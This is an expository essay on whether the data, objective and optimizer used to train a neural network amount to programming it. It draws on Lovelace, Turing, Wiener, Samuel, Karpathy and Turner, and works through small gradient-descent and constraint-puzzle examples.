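# Whether training data and objectives count as programming a learned system

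## Lovelace's objection, Turing's learning machine and how a network is trained

A neural network is a computer system that turns inputs into outputs using adjustable numbers called weights. Engineers do not enter the weights by hand. They gather examples (the training data), choose a formula that scores the network's outputs (the objective), and run a procedure that changes the weights little by little to improve the score (the optimizer). The final weights determine what the network does, such as sorting photographs, playing a game or writing prose.

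Engineers therefore choose what goes into training but do not write the rules that come out of it, and people disagree about whether this is programming. Some hold that choosing the data, objective and optimizer is an indirect way of programming, where a program is a set of instructions that makes a computer process information in one way rather than another. Others hold that training finds solutions nobody specified. To specify a solution is to fix in advance what a system should do for a given input, so that a departure counts as an error. The answer bears on how well developers can foresee a system's behaviour and whom to hold responsible for it.

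In 1843 the English mathematician Ada Lovelace wrote a remark about a computer that existed only as a design. Later writers drew from it what is now called the Lovelace objection, that a machine originates nothing and does only what people know how to order it to do.

### Lovelace's remark and Hartree's reading of it

The computer was the Analytical Engine, a mechanical, general-purpose calculating machine that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. Luigi Menabrea, an Italian mathematician, published an account of it in French in October 1842. Lovelace translated the account the following year and added notes that more than doubled its length. The last note, Note G, ends with a table of the steps by which the engine could compute the Bernoulli numbers, a sequence of fractions used in many formulas. Many writers call that table the first computer program.

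Lovelace opens Note G by warning against exaggerated ideas of the engine's powers. "The Analytical Engine has no pretensions whatever to originate anything," she wrote. "It can do whatever we know how to order it to perform." She thought it could follow a mathematical analysis but could not anticipate any truth, and that its purpose was to help people use what they already knew.

Lovelace believed the engine could produce unknown results, though her remark can sound otherwise out of context. In the preceding note, she pointed out that nobody needs to have worked out a formula before the engine does, as long as the series of operations is known. She also imagined people inventing laws for series at will and obtaining numbers they would not otherwise have thought of, though she expected little practical use from it. So "know how to order" refers to the procedure, and the result may be entirely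 new.

That distinction matters for neural networks because engineers know the series of operations that makes up training but don't know the result beforehand. The result is itself a rule for handling further inputs. In Lovelace's worked examples, by contrast, the engine's results are numbers and coefficients, and the procedure is on punched cards that a person prepared.

Her remark owes much of its later fame to Douglas Hartree, a physicist and computing pioneer who quoted it in his 1949 book *Calculating Instruments and Machines*. Gonçalves's *Can machines think?* reproduces two relevant passages. In the first, Hartree recalled protesting in *The Times* against the phrase "electronic brain", because the designer and operator do all the thinking beforehand and the machine follows their instructions exactly, even when the instructions involve "judgment". He later found that Lovelace had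 made the same point a century earlier. In the second, he wrote that her remark did not rule out equipment that could "think for itself", or in which someone could set up a conditioned reflex as a basis for learning, but that the machines built or planned at the time did not seem to him to have this property. Hartree thus took her to be describing particular machines and left open whether others could learn.

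### Turing's child machine

Alan Turing described the universal computer in 1936. In a February 1947 lecture quoted by Gonçalves, he granted that machines carry out only the processes people instruct them to carry out, in the sense that if they do anything else they have made a mistake. He then asked whether people must always give them jobs that the user understands at every step. He wanted a machine that could learn from experience, and he thought it could do this by altering its own instructions.

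Gonçalves argues that Hartree's challenge helped turn Turing towards learning, since Turing's papers do not mention machine learning before the two men gave newspaper interviews in November 1946. The evidence is circumstantial, because it rests on the absence of earlier mentions in the surviving record, and because at about the same time Turing wrote to the psychiatrist Ross Ashby about machines that go beyond reflexes.

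Turing's full reply came three years later in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), which gives Lovelace two answers of very different quality. In a list of objections to thinking machines, he recast hers as the claim that a machine can never take people by surprise, and replied that machines often surprised him, usually because he had calculated carelessly what to expect. He thought the objection rested on the false assumption that anyone who grasps a fact immediately grasps all its consequences. The University of Birmingham's *What got lost in translation when Alan Turing translated Ada Lovelace* calls Turing's swap of "originate" for "surprise" peculiar, which seems right. Lovelace had already allowed that people would not know the results in advance, and a result nobody expected can still come from someone's instructions.

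Turing's better answer starts from the amount of work that programming would take. He guessed that a machine would need about a billion binary digits of storage to do well in the imitation game, his test of whether a machine can pass for a human in typed conversation. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day. At that rate, sixty people might finish the program in fifty years if they threw nothing away. He therefore proposed writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then educating it. He pictured the child's brain as a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank sheets, and hoped that the mechanism would be easy to program.

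Part of the machine's education would consist of rewards and punishments. The builder arranges the machine so that a punishment signal makes the actions shortly before it less likely to recur, and a reward makes them more likely. Turing had taught one simple machine a few things this way, but he thought the method too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success. He also noted that a teacher with no other channel can convey no more information than the number of rewards and punishments given. He therefore wanted a separate, "unemotional" channel through which the teacher could give orders in a symbolic language.

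Turing noticed that a learning machine seems contradictory, because a machine's rules should completely describe how it will react, whatever its history, and so should never change. His answer was that the rules of operation stay the same, while the rules that learning changes are of a humbler kind, "claiming only an ephemeral validity". He compared this to the Constitution of the United States. Training a modern network involves the same two levels, since the optimizer's formula for changing the weights stays fixed during the run while the weights change. People who agree with Lovelace tend to cite the fixed formula, and those who disagree tend to cite the changing weights.

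In the passage that bears most directly on Lovelace, Turing wrote that the teacher of a learning machine will often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though still able to some extent to predict the pupil's behaviour. He contrasted this with ordinary computing, in which the programmer aims at a clear mental picture of the machine's state at every moment. The view that a machine can only do what people know how to order it to do, he wrote, "appears strange in face of this". He added in a footnote that Lovelace's sentence lacks the word "only". The correction is fair, but it softens her position less than it might appear to, because in the preceding sentence she denied outright that the engine originates anything.

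Abramson (2008), in *Turing's Responses to Two Objections*, argued that learning machines mattered to Turing because of Lovelace's objection, and not because of the "mathematical objection", which holds that theorems of logic set limits on machines that human minds escape. Abramson (2011), in *Descartes' influence on Turing*, stated the idea as a condition that a computer can think only if its behaviour is unpredictable even to someone who has access to its program. He called this the epistemic-limitation condition.

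His evidence comes largely from Turing's talks of the following two years. In a BBC broadcast on 15 May 1951, Turing said that if a program led a machine to do something interesting which its authors had not anticipated, he would be "inclined to say that the machine had originated something", and would not credit all the originality to the authors. In another talk that year he discussed a teacher who arranges a machine's experiences so that its structure builds up into a form the teacher intended all along. He called this a gross form of cheating, almost as bad as hiding a man inside the machine. So Turing did not think that learning automatically defeats Lovelace's objection, because a teacher can use education to install a finished design of their own.

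Abramson supports the strict wording, "even to someone who has access to its program", with an example. A composer devises a clever algorithm that outputs symphonies she wrote years ago, tells nobody how it works and dies. Every listener finds the output unpredictable, yet nobody would credit the computer with the symphonies. Output that is unpredictable only because people don't know the program is therefore not enough. On this reading, Turing needed a machine that people fail to predict even when they can read its program, and his own 1936 proof implies that such machines exist.

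Abramson convincingly links learning to origination, since Turing makes the same link in his 1950 paper. That paper gives weaker support to the strict condition, because Turing allowed the teacher some power of prediction. He also introduced the child machine as a way to save work, which is why some readers treat learning as a mere convenience. Proudfoot (2020), in *Rethinking Turing's Test and the Philosophical Implications*, offers a rival account in which intelligence, for Turing, depends partly on how observers respond to a machine. A teacher's ignorance would then matter because of its effect on the observer.

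Turing also sketched networks of simple neuron-like parts, which he called "unorganised machines", but they seem to have had little influence. According to *On Alan Turing's Anticipation of Connectionism*, even Frank Rosenblatt, who invented the perceptron, an early trainable network, seems not to have heard of them. Engineers came to today's methods by other routes. The smallest possible example is enough to show how these methods work.

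### Training a network that has one weight

Take a network with a single weight, w. It multiplies whatever input x it receives by w, so its output is y = wx. The training data are two examples: for input 1 the right output is 2, and for input 2 it is 4. The objective is the mean squared error. For each example, subtract the right output from the network's output and square the difference, then average the two squares:

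L(w) = ½[(w − 2)² + (2w − 4)²] = 2.5(w − 2)²

The optimizer is gradient descent. At each step it computes the slope of the error at the current weight, here 5(w − 2), multiplies it by a step size, and subtracts the product from the weight. A negative slope means that a larger w would lower the error, so the weight goes up. Start at w = 0 with a step size of 0.1:

| Step | Weight | Outputs for inputs 1 and 2 | Error | Slope | Change to the weight |
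|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 and 0 | 10 | −10 | +1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 and 2 | 2.5 | −5 | +0.5 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 and 3 | 0.625 | −2.5 | +0.25 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 1.75 and 3.5 | 0.156 | −1.25 | +0.125 |

Each step halves the remaining distance to 2. After ten steps the weight is about 1.998, and it keeps approaching 2 without reaching it.

The engineer supplied the form y = wx, the two examples, the error formula, the starting point and the step size. Nobody typed in the final weight, 2, but the data determine it, because 2 is the only weight that gives both right answers. Anyone could have found it by hand by setting the slope of the error to zero. The starting point doesn't affect where the weight ends up, but the step size can. At a step size of 0.4 the weight alternates between 0 and 4 forever, and at anything larger the jumps grow.

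The objective also affects the learned weight when the examples disagree. If the second right answer is 5 instead of 4, a weight of 2 fits one example and a weight of 2.5 fits the other. The mean squared error is then lowest at a weight of 2.4, a number that appears nowhere in the data. If the engineer averages the sizes of the differences instead of their squares, the best weight is 2.5.

Whether the engineer has ordered the machine to double its input depends on whether she already knew the rule, which the arithmetic does not show. If she wrote the two examples to convey doubling, she was indirectly stating a rule she knew, much like the teacher whom Turing accused of cheating. If the inputs were instead weights hung on a spring and the outputs were laboratory measurements of how far it stretched, the calculation would be the same, but the number 2 would be a fact about the spring that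 she did not know before. Presumably neither case would have troubled Lovelace, since the engineer knew the operations in both.

### What changes with billions of weights

Large networks learn by the same procedure. For each weight, the computer calculates how the error would change if that weight alone moved slightly, and then it moves all the weights together. There are too many examples to score at once, so the optimizer uses a small batch at a time. The weights start at random values because parts of a network that start identical would receive identical changes and stay identical. A number called the seed determines the random choices, including these starting values and the order of the examples.

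One difference from the small case is that the training data may not determine a single answer. This can happen with only two weights. For example, a network might take two inputs and output a times the first plus b times the second. It is trained on two examples in which the inputs are equal: (1, 1) should give 2, and (2, 2) should give 4. Any a and b that add up to 2 fit both examples exactly. With the same error formula and a step size of 0.1, training from a = 0 and b = 0 reaches a = 1 and b = 1 in one step, while training from a = 3 and b = 0 reaches a = 2.5 and b = −0.5 in one step. Both results fit the training data, but on the new input (1, 0) the first network outputs 1 and the second outputs 2.5.

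A trained network's generalization is how it behaves on inputs that were not in its training data. The inductive bias of an architecture and optimizer is their tendency to settle on some well-fitting solutions rather than others. Turing expected something like this when he described learning as a search for behaviour that satisfies the teacher. He thought there were probably very many satisfactory solutions and recommended a random element in the search.

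Another difference is legibility. If a network's only weight is 2, anyone who looks at it can see that the network doubles its input. Nobody can read billions of weights that way, because each one affects a great many outputs and means little alone. The people who train a large network are therefore normally in the position of Turing's teacher, who is largely ignorant of what happens inside the learning machine. The field of interpretability tries to work out how a network computes its outputs from its weights and internal activity.

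Developers of large language models usually train them in several stages, and people contribute something different in each. Pretraining starts from random weights and adjusts them until the network is good at predicting its training data, typically the next fragment of text in a very large collection. Most of that text was written by people who never had the network in mind. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller set of examples that developers chose or wrote to bring out a particular behaviour, which is closer to the engineer who writes out examples of doubling. Reinforcement learning scores the network's own outputs with a reward and changes the weights so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. People only have to supply a way of scoring outputs and need not write correct ones, as with Turing's rewards and punishments.

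### Three questions

People who argue about whether training is programming are often answering different questions.

*Is the trained network a program?* The one-weight network multiplies its input by 2. If someone had typed "multiply by 2" into a computer, nobody would hesitate to call that a program. The definition above, instructions that make a computer process information in one way rather than another, doesn't require that a human write or read the instructions. One can object that the weights are only data, and that the program is the short piece of code that multiplies by them. Either way, the question is about the finished network, not how it was produced.

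Training a network from data, an objective and an optimizer resembles compiling a program from source code. A compiler mechanically translates the text programmers write into machine instructions. Training is mechanical too, and an engineer who dislikes the result can edit the data and run it again. Arthur Samuel, who wrote an early checkers program that learned, defended Lovelace's view on related grounds. But a compiler has to preserve what the source code already means, and it is unclear whether two training examples, each with a pair of equal inputs, mean anything about the input (1, 0).

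*Did the people who chose the data and objective specify what the network does?* This question is about intentions and standards of correctness. The engineer who wanted doubling can call an output of 7 for the input 3 a mistake, while the engineer with the spring has to measure the spring to find out. In a note to *Turing's Responses to Two Objections*, Abramson preferred to say that people "created" a machine, because things people design typically behave in some way the designer conceived, and things people create may not. In the two-weight example, whoever chose the data decided what the network should do with (1, 1) and (2, 2). Nobody decided whether (1, 0) should give 1 or 2.5, even though the result is a program on most definitions and the process that produced it was as mechanical as compiling.

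## The argument that data, objective and optimizer are the program

### Wiener and Samuel in *Science*, 1960

In December 1959 Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines and living beings), gave a lecture on the dangers of automation. *Science* published a version the following May as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). In it he attacked a belief he attributed to the man in the street, that "nothing can come out of the machine which has not been put into it". He thought this popular form of Lovelace's objection made people complacent, because those who hold it tend to assume that people can interfere with a machine at any time and change what it does.

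Wiener's main example was programs that play checkers. The simplest kind scores each possible move by combining a few factors, such as pieces gained and freedom of movement, each with a fixed weight, and plays the move with the highest score. A learning program periodically reviews past games, works out which weighting of the factors best matches the games won, and plays on with that weighting. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of learning, such machines were markedly better than the person who had programmed them. He concluded that they "escape from the completely effective control of the man who has made them". He granted that the list of factors might be rigid, but he thought the machines showed originality in their tactics and even in the detailed weighting of their strategy.

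He allowed that people may in principle be able to understand every element of such a machine's behaviour, but possibly not until long after the machine has finished its task, or even for generations.

Arthur Samuel, who wrote the IBM checkers program, answered Wiener in *Science* that September. He wrote that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that "nothing comes out which has not been put in", apart from the occasional malfunction (reprinted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). In his view, the intentions a machine seems to show are either the programmer's own, "specified in advance", or secondary ones "derived" from those by the programmer's rules. He added that anyone who disagrees must believe either in magic or that human will is an illusion and people act as mechanically as machines.

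"Specified in advance" seems to conflict with what he had published a year earlier. Samuel (1959), in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, described giving the program a list of factors that seemed to bear on the game, but "whose correct signs and relative weights are unknown and unspecified". A factor's sign determines whether more of it is good or bad, so Samuel had not told the program which features of a position were worth having. The two statements are compatible if what he specified in advance was the aim of winning, and if the program's setting of the weights counts as deriving secondary intentions from that aim.

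Samuel held this view for the rest of his career, as far as his later papers show. In draft comments on one of Wiener's older articles, Samuel (1981) complained of an "almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation" in Wiener's later writing and gave the 1960 article as his example. In one draft, he wrote that people who followed Wiener were "doing science and civilization a disservice in flaying the computer for man's failings". In *A.I. Where It Has Been and Where It Is Going*, the draft of a talk, Samuel (1983) called computers "obedient servants" that will learn if people tell them to learn and tell them how. His comments of September 1984 on three other papers by Wiener are milder. He conceded that Wiener's timely warnings had perhaps saved people from some of the troubles Wiener foresaw, but those were the troubles of moving to an automated economy and had nothing to do with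 whether machines originate anything.

Wiener and Samuel contradicted each other less than their tone suggests, because their claims can both be true of the same checkers program. Wiener mostly argued that programmers may not know in advance what a learning machine will do, or understand it in time to stop it. Samuel argued that whatever the machine does originates with the programmer.

### From "derived" to "ordered"

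Applied to today's networks, Samuel's reply becomes an argument in four steps:

1. People choose every input to training: the data, the objective, the optimizer, the seed and the architecture (the pattern in which the weights combine the inputs).
2. Training turns these inputs into weights by fixed rules.
3. The trained network therefore derives entirely from what people chose.
4. Therefore people ordered the network to do whatever it does.

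In *Against Machine Originality*, an essay from a student writing contest, Fung (2025) defends Lovelace in much this way. Fung argues that machine learning stays derivative because programmers deliberately select the parameters, training material and feedback, and that ChatGPT depends entirely on "deliberately curated human data".

Fung argues that machine learning stays derivative because programmers deliberately select the parameters, training material and feedback, and that ChatGPT depends entirely on "deliberately curated human data".

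People choose every input only if "choose" covers very different acts. The engineer who writes out examples of doubling chooses what each one conveys. The engineer who measures a spring chooses to measure it, but the numbers depend on the spring. Samuel drew on the many volumes of annotated games that checkers players had published, according to the memorial article *Arthur Samuel*, so other people's judgments of good and bad moves went into his program too. The developers of a language model choose a vast collection of text, most of which none of them has read. Fung's phrase "deliberately curated" fits their decision about the collection, but not every sentence in it. In reinforcement learning, the network learns from its own outputs. In all these cases, developers choose a procedure for supplying the inputs. This is a weaker claim than that they choose every input, but it is enough for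 the next two steps.

The claim that training follows fixed rules is nearly true. Computers round off fractions, so adding the same three numbers in a different order can change the last digit, and processors working in parallel do not always add in the same order. Two runs with identical settings can therefore produce different results. Nobody chose the difference, but rounding errors don't make a system original any more than fixed rules do.

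If the inputs and rules fix the weights, the trained network does derive from them. But it derives from the spring as well as from the engineer, which the phrase "put in" hides. The measurements she put in contained a fact about the spring that she did not know.

The argument fails when it moves from "derives from" to "ordered". Suppose the organiser of a lottery draws the winning ticket with a pseudorandom number generator, a short program that turns a starting number into a long series of numbers with no obvious pattern. She chose the generator, the starting number and the list of tickets, and the generator follows fixed rules, so the winner derives entirely from her choices. Yet nobody would say she ordered that ticket to win. If she had worked out beforehand which starting number would make her cousin's ticket win and used it, she would have ordered the result and committed fraud. The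 generator runs the same way in both cases, but only in the second did she know and intend the result. The same difference separates Turing's cheating teacher from an honest one.

Samuel could answer that he was talking about intentions. He wanted the program to win, so a heavier weight on a useful factor served his own goal, and he would have recognised this because he had written the list of factors. This works fairly well for the program's good moves. But Wiener also noted that checkers machines played the endgame clumsily because they used the same strategy at every stage. The clumsy endgames followed from the programmers' rules as strictly as the good moves did, and presumably no programmer intended them. So a result can follow from the programmer's rules without being what the programmer intended. Samuel's answer is weaker still for a network with billions of weights, because nobody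 wrote a list of factors in which to recognise a purpose.

In a 1962 article that he quoted in his 1983 talk, Samuel wrote that the limitation is "not in the machine but in man", and then stated the paradox that to make machines that appear smarter than man, man must be smarter than the machine. The paradox goes away once we distinguish specifying a procedure from specifying its results. Samuel had to be clever enough to write a program that learned checkers, but he could do that without being good enough at the game to find the moves that beat him.

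Wiener returned to the question in religious terms in *God and Golem, Inc*, whose preface is dated August 1963. He cited Samuel's program and asked whether a creator can play a significant game against his own creature. In the Book of Job and *Paradise Lost*, the Devil is one of God's creatures and seems to derive all his power to act from God. Wiener reasoned that if the contest between them is real, God could lose it and so is not omnipotent. A programmer is a limited creator, so his losing to his program raises no such problem. He does not know its next move, even though everything it can do comes from him.

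Another difficulty is that people also derive from things they did not choose, such as their genes, upbringing and schooling. If derivation were enough for ordering, parents and teachers would have ordered a child's ideas. Samuel rejected the comparison by insisting on human will, and Fung rejects it by arguing that children can revise their goals and interests while ChatGPT cannot. Either may be right about how people differ from machines, but then the deciding factor is will or the ability to revise goals, not derivation. A machine that rewrote its own goals by fixed rules would pass the first three steps as easily as a checkers program does.

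The conclusion that data, objective and optimizer are the program is defensible if it means only that people ordered the training and that training involves nothing magical. Lovelace would have agreed, since she expected people to know the operations and not the results. Read this way, however, the conclusion adds nothing to the claim that training follows rules people chose, and it leaves open whether anyone ordered a particular behaviour.

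### Data as source code

Programmers already accept a gap between what they write and what the machine runs. Someone who writes a line of C code has probably never seen the machine instructions the compiler makes from it, yet nobody doubts that she ordered them. If training data worked like source code, developers would likewise have ordered a trained network's behaviour without knowing any of its weights. This argument is better than Samuel's because it explains how a person's order could reach the machine.

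Andrej Karpathy, then head of AI at Tesla, popularized the comparison in his 2017 essay "Software 2.0". In ordinary software, which he calls Software 1.0, a programmer writes explicit instructions. In Software 2.0 the code is the weights, a claim Boykis (2017) quotes in *Data ex machina*, a critical reply. People only state constraints on the program they want, such as pairs of inputs and outputs, and a computer searches for a program that fits. In Karpathy's analogy, the source code consists of the dataset, which defines the behaviour, and the architecture, which provides a skeleton with the weights left blank. Training compiles these into the finished network, which corresponds to the machine code file that a user runs.

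Karpathy still held this view in November 2025, when he said that by specifying objectives and searching for networks that score well, people write programs they could never have written by hand. Some developers go further and hold that a model is its dataset. Courts have also discussed the comparison with compiling.

Karpathy's own wording leaves some doubt about who writes the program. An abstract for one of his talks, on Tenstorrent's *Andrej Karpathy on Building the Software 2.0 Stack*, defines Software 2.0 as code "written by an optimization" and says datasets "indirectly influence the code". Source code, by contrast, directly determines what the machine code has to do. *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, a summary of his later scheme, identifies the program as the weights in Software 2.0 and as the prompt in Software 3.0, where people type requests to a language model.

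Much of the analogy holds in practice. An engineer can rebuild a network from its data and settings, apart from small rounding differences, much as she can rebuild an application from its source code. She can keep each version of the dataset, compare the networks they produce and go back to an earlier one. She can also fix a fault by editing the data. For example, the two-weight network that started from a = 3 and b = 0 gave 2.5 for the input (1, 0). If the engineer wants 1 instead, she can add that input and output to the two training examples and train again. Only a = 1 and b = 1 fit all three examples, so training reaches those weights from any starting point if the step size is small enough.

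Karpathy's team at Tesla worked this way on a larger scale. Collins's notes on one of his talks mention a fault that made the windshield wipers come on in tunnels. To fix such faults, engineers have to notice them, decide which images are worth paying someone to label, and train the system again. In keeping with this, the Full Stack Deep Learning course notes *Andrej Karpathy (Tesla)* describe a division of labour in which "2.0 programmers" label data and ordinary programmers maintain the infrastructure around the dataset.

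### Petricek's comparison of the two kinds of system

Boykis objected that people understand software by reading its source code and changing it, and that weights are hard to examine. Petricek (2020), in *Is deep learning a new kind of programming*, turned this sort of complaint into a test. He took it from the physicist Percy Bridgman, who held that a concept is nothing more than the set of operations people use with it. On that view, length measured with a ruler and length measured by the travel time of light are different concepts. Petricek asked the same about programs and compared four operations:

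| Operation | Ordinary program | Deep network |
|---|---|---|
| Running it | The machine carries out a long series of instructions on some data | The same |
| Making it | A programmer writes the logic | Training adjusts numbers to fit sample data |
| Understanding it | People study the code or ask whoever wrote it | Unclear how anyone would do this |
| Verifying it | People can prove, with effort, that it meets its specification | People can check the arithmetic, but proving anything about what the network does is tricky |

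Neural networks resemble ordinary software only in that both can be run. Petricek acknowledged that size also makes ordinary software hard to understand, and that proving a realistic compiler correct is a different job from proving an algorithm of a few lines correct. But he thought networks were harder to understand, partly because the number of paths along which data can flow grows exponentially with the number of layers. He took this reason from a 2019 paper by Florian Boge and Paul Grünke on computing in physics. If each layer has ten units and every unit connects to all those in the next layer, six layers give a million paths and seven give ten million.

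He also pointed out that a person wrote every line of an ordinary program, so somebody knows, or once knew, why each line is there. To explain one weight in a network, someone would have to retrace the whole course of training. This seems to be his best point, though machine code complicates it, because nobody wrote the individual instructions in a compiled file either. Still, an engineer can usually trace a compiled instruction back to a particular line of source, whereas a weight generally results from a great many examples at once.

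Bridgman's standard is too strict to settle whether a network is a program. Samuel recalled in 1983 that he wrote his first checkers program directly in octal, using base-8 numbers for machine instructions, and assigned every memory location by hand, because nobody had yet invented the assembler, a tool that translates readable abbreviations into those numbers. When assemblers arrived, he wrote a "disassembly" program to convert his running code into symbols. Writing, reading and correcting the code became different operations, so by Bridgman's standard it became a different kind of program, even though its moves need not have changed. The standard is more useful for showing what people can and cannot do with a network. Samuel could convert his code because each number stood for one instruction, whereas a single weight in a large network has no such fixed meaning to translate.

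### Where data stop working like source code

Training examples have no fixed meaning either. If the one-weight network is trained only on the example "input 2 gives 5", its weight becomes 2.5. Adding the example "input 1 gives 2" lowers the weight to 2.4, and entering that second example twice lowers it to about 2.33. In an ordinary program, repeating a line that sets a variable to 2 changes nothing. Correcting one example can also change the output for another. If an engineer starts with the doubling data and changes the answer for input 2 from 4 to 5, the network's output for input 1 moves from 2 to 2.4, though she did not change that example. In ordinary code she could add a special case for input 2 and leave the rest alone. A larger network can more easily fit both answers, but how the correction affects other inputs still depends on the architecture, the starting weights and the rest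 of the data.

The comparison with compilers is also strained because compilers have to preserve meaning. A programming language's definition specifies what a source program should do, and a compiler is correct if its machine code does the same for every input the definition covers. Two correct compilers may produce quite different machine code from one source file, but if the results differ on any of those inputs, at least one compiler has a bug. The two runs of the two-weight network give different outputs for the input (1, 0), yet neither contains an error, because the data don't determine which output is right.

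A defender of the analogy could reasonably reply that inputs outside the training data may be like undefined behaviour in C. The definition of C deliberately leaves some cases open, such as what happens when a program adds 1 to the largest number that a signed integer variable can hold, and correct compilers may treat these cases differently. But C programmers try to keep undefined behaviour out of their programs, while people train networks in order to use them on inputs that are not in the data. If the behaviour on those inputs is undefined, then nobody has defined the behaviour that people train the network to get.

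The wiper example shows how engineers can give orders through data. They could call wiping in a tunnel a fault because, before they looked at any data, they wanted the wipers to run when the windshield was wet. When ordinary software misbehaves, a programmer can often find the line responsible. Here, presumably no single image taught the network to wipe in tunnels, and the collection as a whole failed to rule it out. By adding correctly labeled tunnel images, the engineers could get the behavior they wanted in tunnels. This would be an order in the ordinary sense, since they would know what they wanted and would treat anything else as an error. How far the network follows that order in situations they had not thought of depends on how it generalizes.

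## The argument that an objective tests solutions without specifying them

The engineers who fixed Tesla's wipers knew what they wanted, but not which weights would produce it. Critics of the idea that training is programming start from that gap. An objective scores answers but contains no method for producing them, just as setting a puzzle doesn't solve it. On this view, the solution comes from the training, not from the people who wrote the objective.

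### A puzzle with five rules

Suppose a host is deciding which of three people to invite to dinner, and writes down five rules:

1. At least one of Ann and Ben comes.
2. Ann and Ben do not both come.
3. If Ben comes, Cara comes.
4. If Ann comes, Cara comes.
5. If Cara comes, Ben comes.

She scores a guest list by counting the rules it satisfies. There are eight possible lists:

| Guests | Rules broken | Score |
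|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1 | 4 |
| Ann | 4 | 4 |
| Ben | 3 | 4 |
| Cara | 1 and 5 | 3 |
| Ann and Ben | 2, 3 and 4 | 2 |
| Ann and Cara | 5 | 4 |
| Ben and Cara | None | 5 |
| All three | 2 | 4 |

The host could write the rules and check anyone's list against them in a few seconds without knowing that Ben and Cara are the answer. With a hundred people, she could still check a list fairly quickly, but there would be more than 10³⁰ possible lists. If rules may mention three or more people at once, nobody knows a method that is guaranteed to find a good list quickly.

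The score alone doesn't lead to the answer either. Take a simple optimizer that adds or removes one person at a time and makes a change only if the score rises. If it starts with all three guests, it removes Ann and is done. If it starts with nobody, it never moves, because adding Ann or Ben leaves the score at 4 and adding Cara lowers it to 3. The host supplied the same rules both times. (Where gradient descent ends up can depend on the start too, as it did for the two-weight network.)

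So a test is not a method for finding the answer, but the host still specified the answer if specifying means fixing in advance what counts as right. Her rules make every list except Ben and Cara wrong, including lists she never thought about. The argument therefore needs more than the difference between testing an answer and finding one.

### Languages in which the programmer states only the result

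For decades, programmers have written down the conditions a solution must meet and left a program called a solver to find one. The host could type her five rules into a solver almost unchanged, and it would search for a list and return Ben and Cara. Programmers call this constraint programming.

It belongs to a larger family of declarative languages, in which the programmer states what she wants and the machine works out how to get it. The most widely used is SQL, the standard language for querying databases. A librarian who wants the titles of her books from before 1900 can write `SELECT title FROM books WHERE year < 1900`. The database engine might read every row of the table or look up the years in an index, and it may switch between these methods as the library grows, but she doesn't need to know which one it uses. In Prolog, a language based on logic, a programmer can define a grandparent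 as a parent of a parent, list who is whose parent, and ask for someone's grandparents. The engine then searches for people who fit the definition.

Prolog programmers can't ignore the method completely, because putting the same facts and rules in a different order can send the search into an endless loop. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* mentions Prolog as a language that people can read either as statements of fact or as a procedure. Still, people call the librarian's query code, even though it contains less about how to find the books than most training scripts contain about how to find weights.

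The strongest reply to the critics is that writing an SQL query also means stating a test and leaving the search to a machine, and it counts as programming. A defender of the data-as-source-code view can say that the objective states what the developers want, as a query does, and that gradient descent is the engine that does the searching.

### What a database engine guarantees

The comparison fails on what the engine is required to return. The librarian's query determines the correct result for any table of books, including next year's. A correct engine returns every title from before 1900 and no others. If the results include a book from 1950 whose year is recorded correctly, the engine has a bug, and its makers will accept that. SQL does leave some things open, such as the order of the titles when the query doesn't specify one. But the language's documentation covers this, so a programmer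 who cares about the order can specify it.

Training has no comparable guarantee. The two runs of the two-weight network disagreed about the input (1, 0), but that disagreement wasn't a bug in gradient descent. Instead of five rules, a host in the network developer's position would hand over the guest lists from two dinners that went well and ask for a policy for all future dinners. Training can also fail on the examples it scores, as the optimizer that got stuck on the empty list shows.

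One could object that statistics does supply a guarantee. Suppose a developer sets aside n examples that play no part in training, drawn at random from the same source as the inputs the network will meet, and finds an error rate of p on them. A standard inequality then gives her at least 95% confidence that the true error rate is no higher than

p + √(ln 20 / 2n)

With 10,000 examples and 3% errors, the limit on the error rate is about 4.2%. This guarantee is useful, but it covers only a rate, so she can't use it to predict what the network will output for any particular input. It also no longer holds once the inputs start coming from a different source. The guarantee comes from the examples she held back, not from the training.

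The rejoinder is weaker for some kinds of reinforcement learning. The rules of checkers determine who has won any finished game, including games nobody has played, so the objective of winning is complete in the way the host's rules are. By that standard, a move that throws away a won game is a mistake even in a position that never came up in training. Only the guarantee that training will find good moves is missing. When people supply labeled examples, by contrast, the labels cover only the cases in the dataset. How much an objective specifies therefore depends on which cases its scoring rule covers, not on whether a machine did the searching.

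### Specifications and theories

In *Computational Intention*, the philosopher Raymond Turner (2020) offers a good test for whether a description specifies anything. He starts with the definition of the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers, which is the largest number that divides both. The definition can be used to check an answer, while Euclid's algorithm is a way to find one. The algorithm divides one number by the other, then divides the divisor by the remainder, and so on until the remainder is 0. For 48 and 18, the remainders are 12, 6 and 0, so the last divisor, 6, is the answer.

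Turner argues that the definition of greatest common divisor doesn't specify anything by itself. It becomes a specification when someone gives it authority over a program. If the program then returns 3 for 48 and 18 instead of 6, that person keeps the definition and repairs the program. But suppose someone who doesn't know the programming language finds the code on a scrap of paper, runs it on a few pairs of numbers and guesses that it computes greatest common divisors. The same definition is now a theory about the program, and if the program returns 3, he gives up the theory and keeps the program. So the definition's role depends on whether people would change it or the program when the two disagree.

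In the one-weight network example, the engineer who wanted doubling would retrain a network that did anything else, so by this test doubling is her specification. The engineer with the spring has no such rule in mind, but she would also retrain the network if its output didn't match the spring. Her specification is that the network should match the spring, though she doesn't know what that requires until she measures. People can therefore specify a result they don't know, as the host did, but only if they or something they have appealed to settles it.

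Turner thinks a description often starts as a theory and becomes a specification. A software company might begin with a rough theory of what its client needs, revise it after interviews, and then adopt it as the specification. Borrowing a phrase from Wittgenstein, he says an empirical statement is "hardened into a rule". Something similar happens with trained networks, but often only after a behaviour has appeared. Developers notice that a network does something, form a theory of when it does it, and then decide whether to keep the behaviour or train it away. Departures from that decision then count as errors. The behaviour's first appearance didn't depart from anything they had fixed, unless some broader requirement already covered it.

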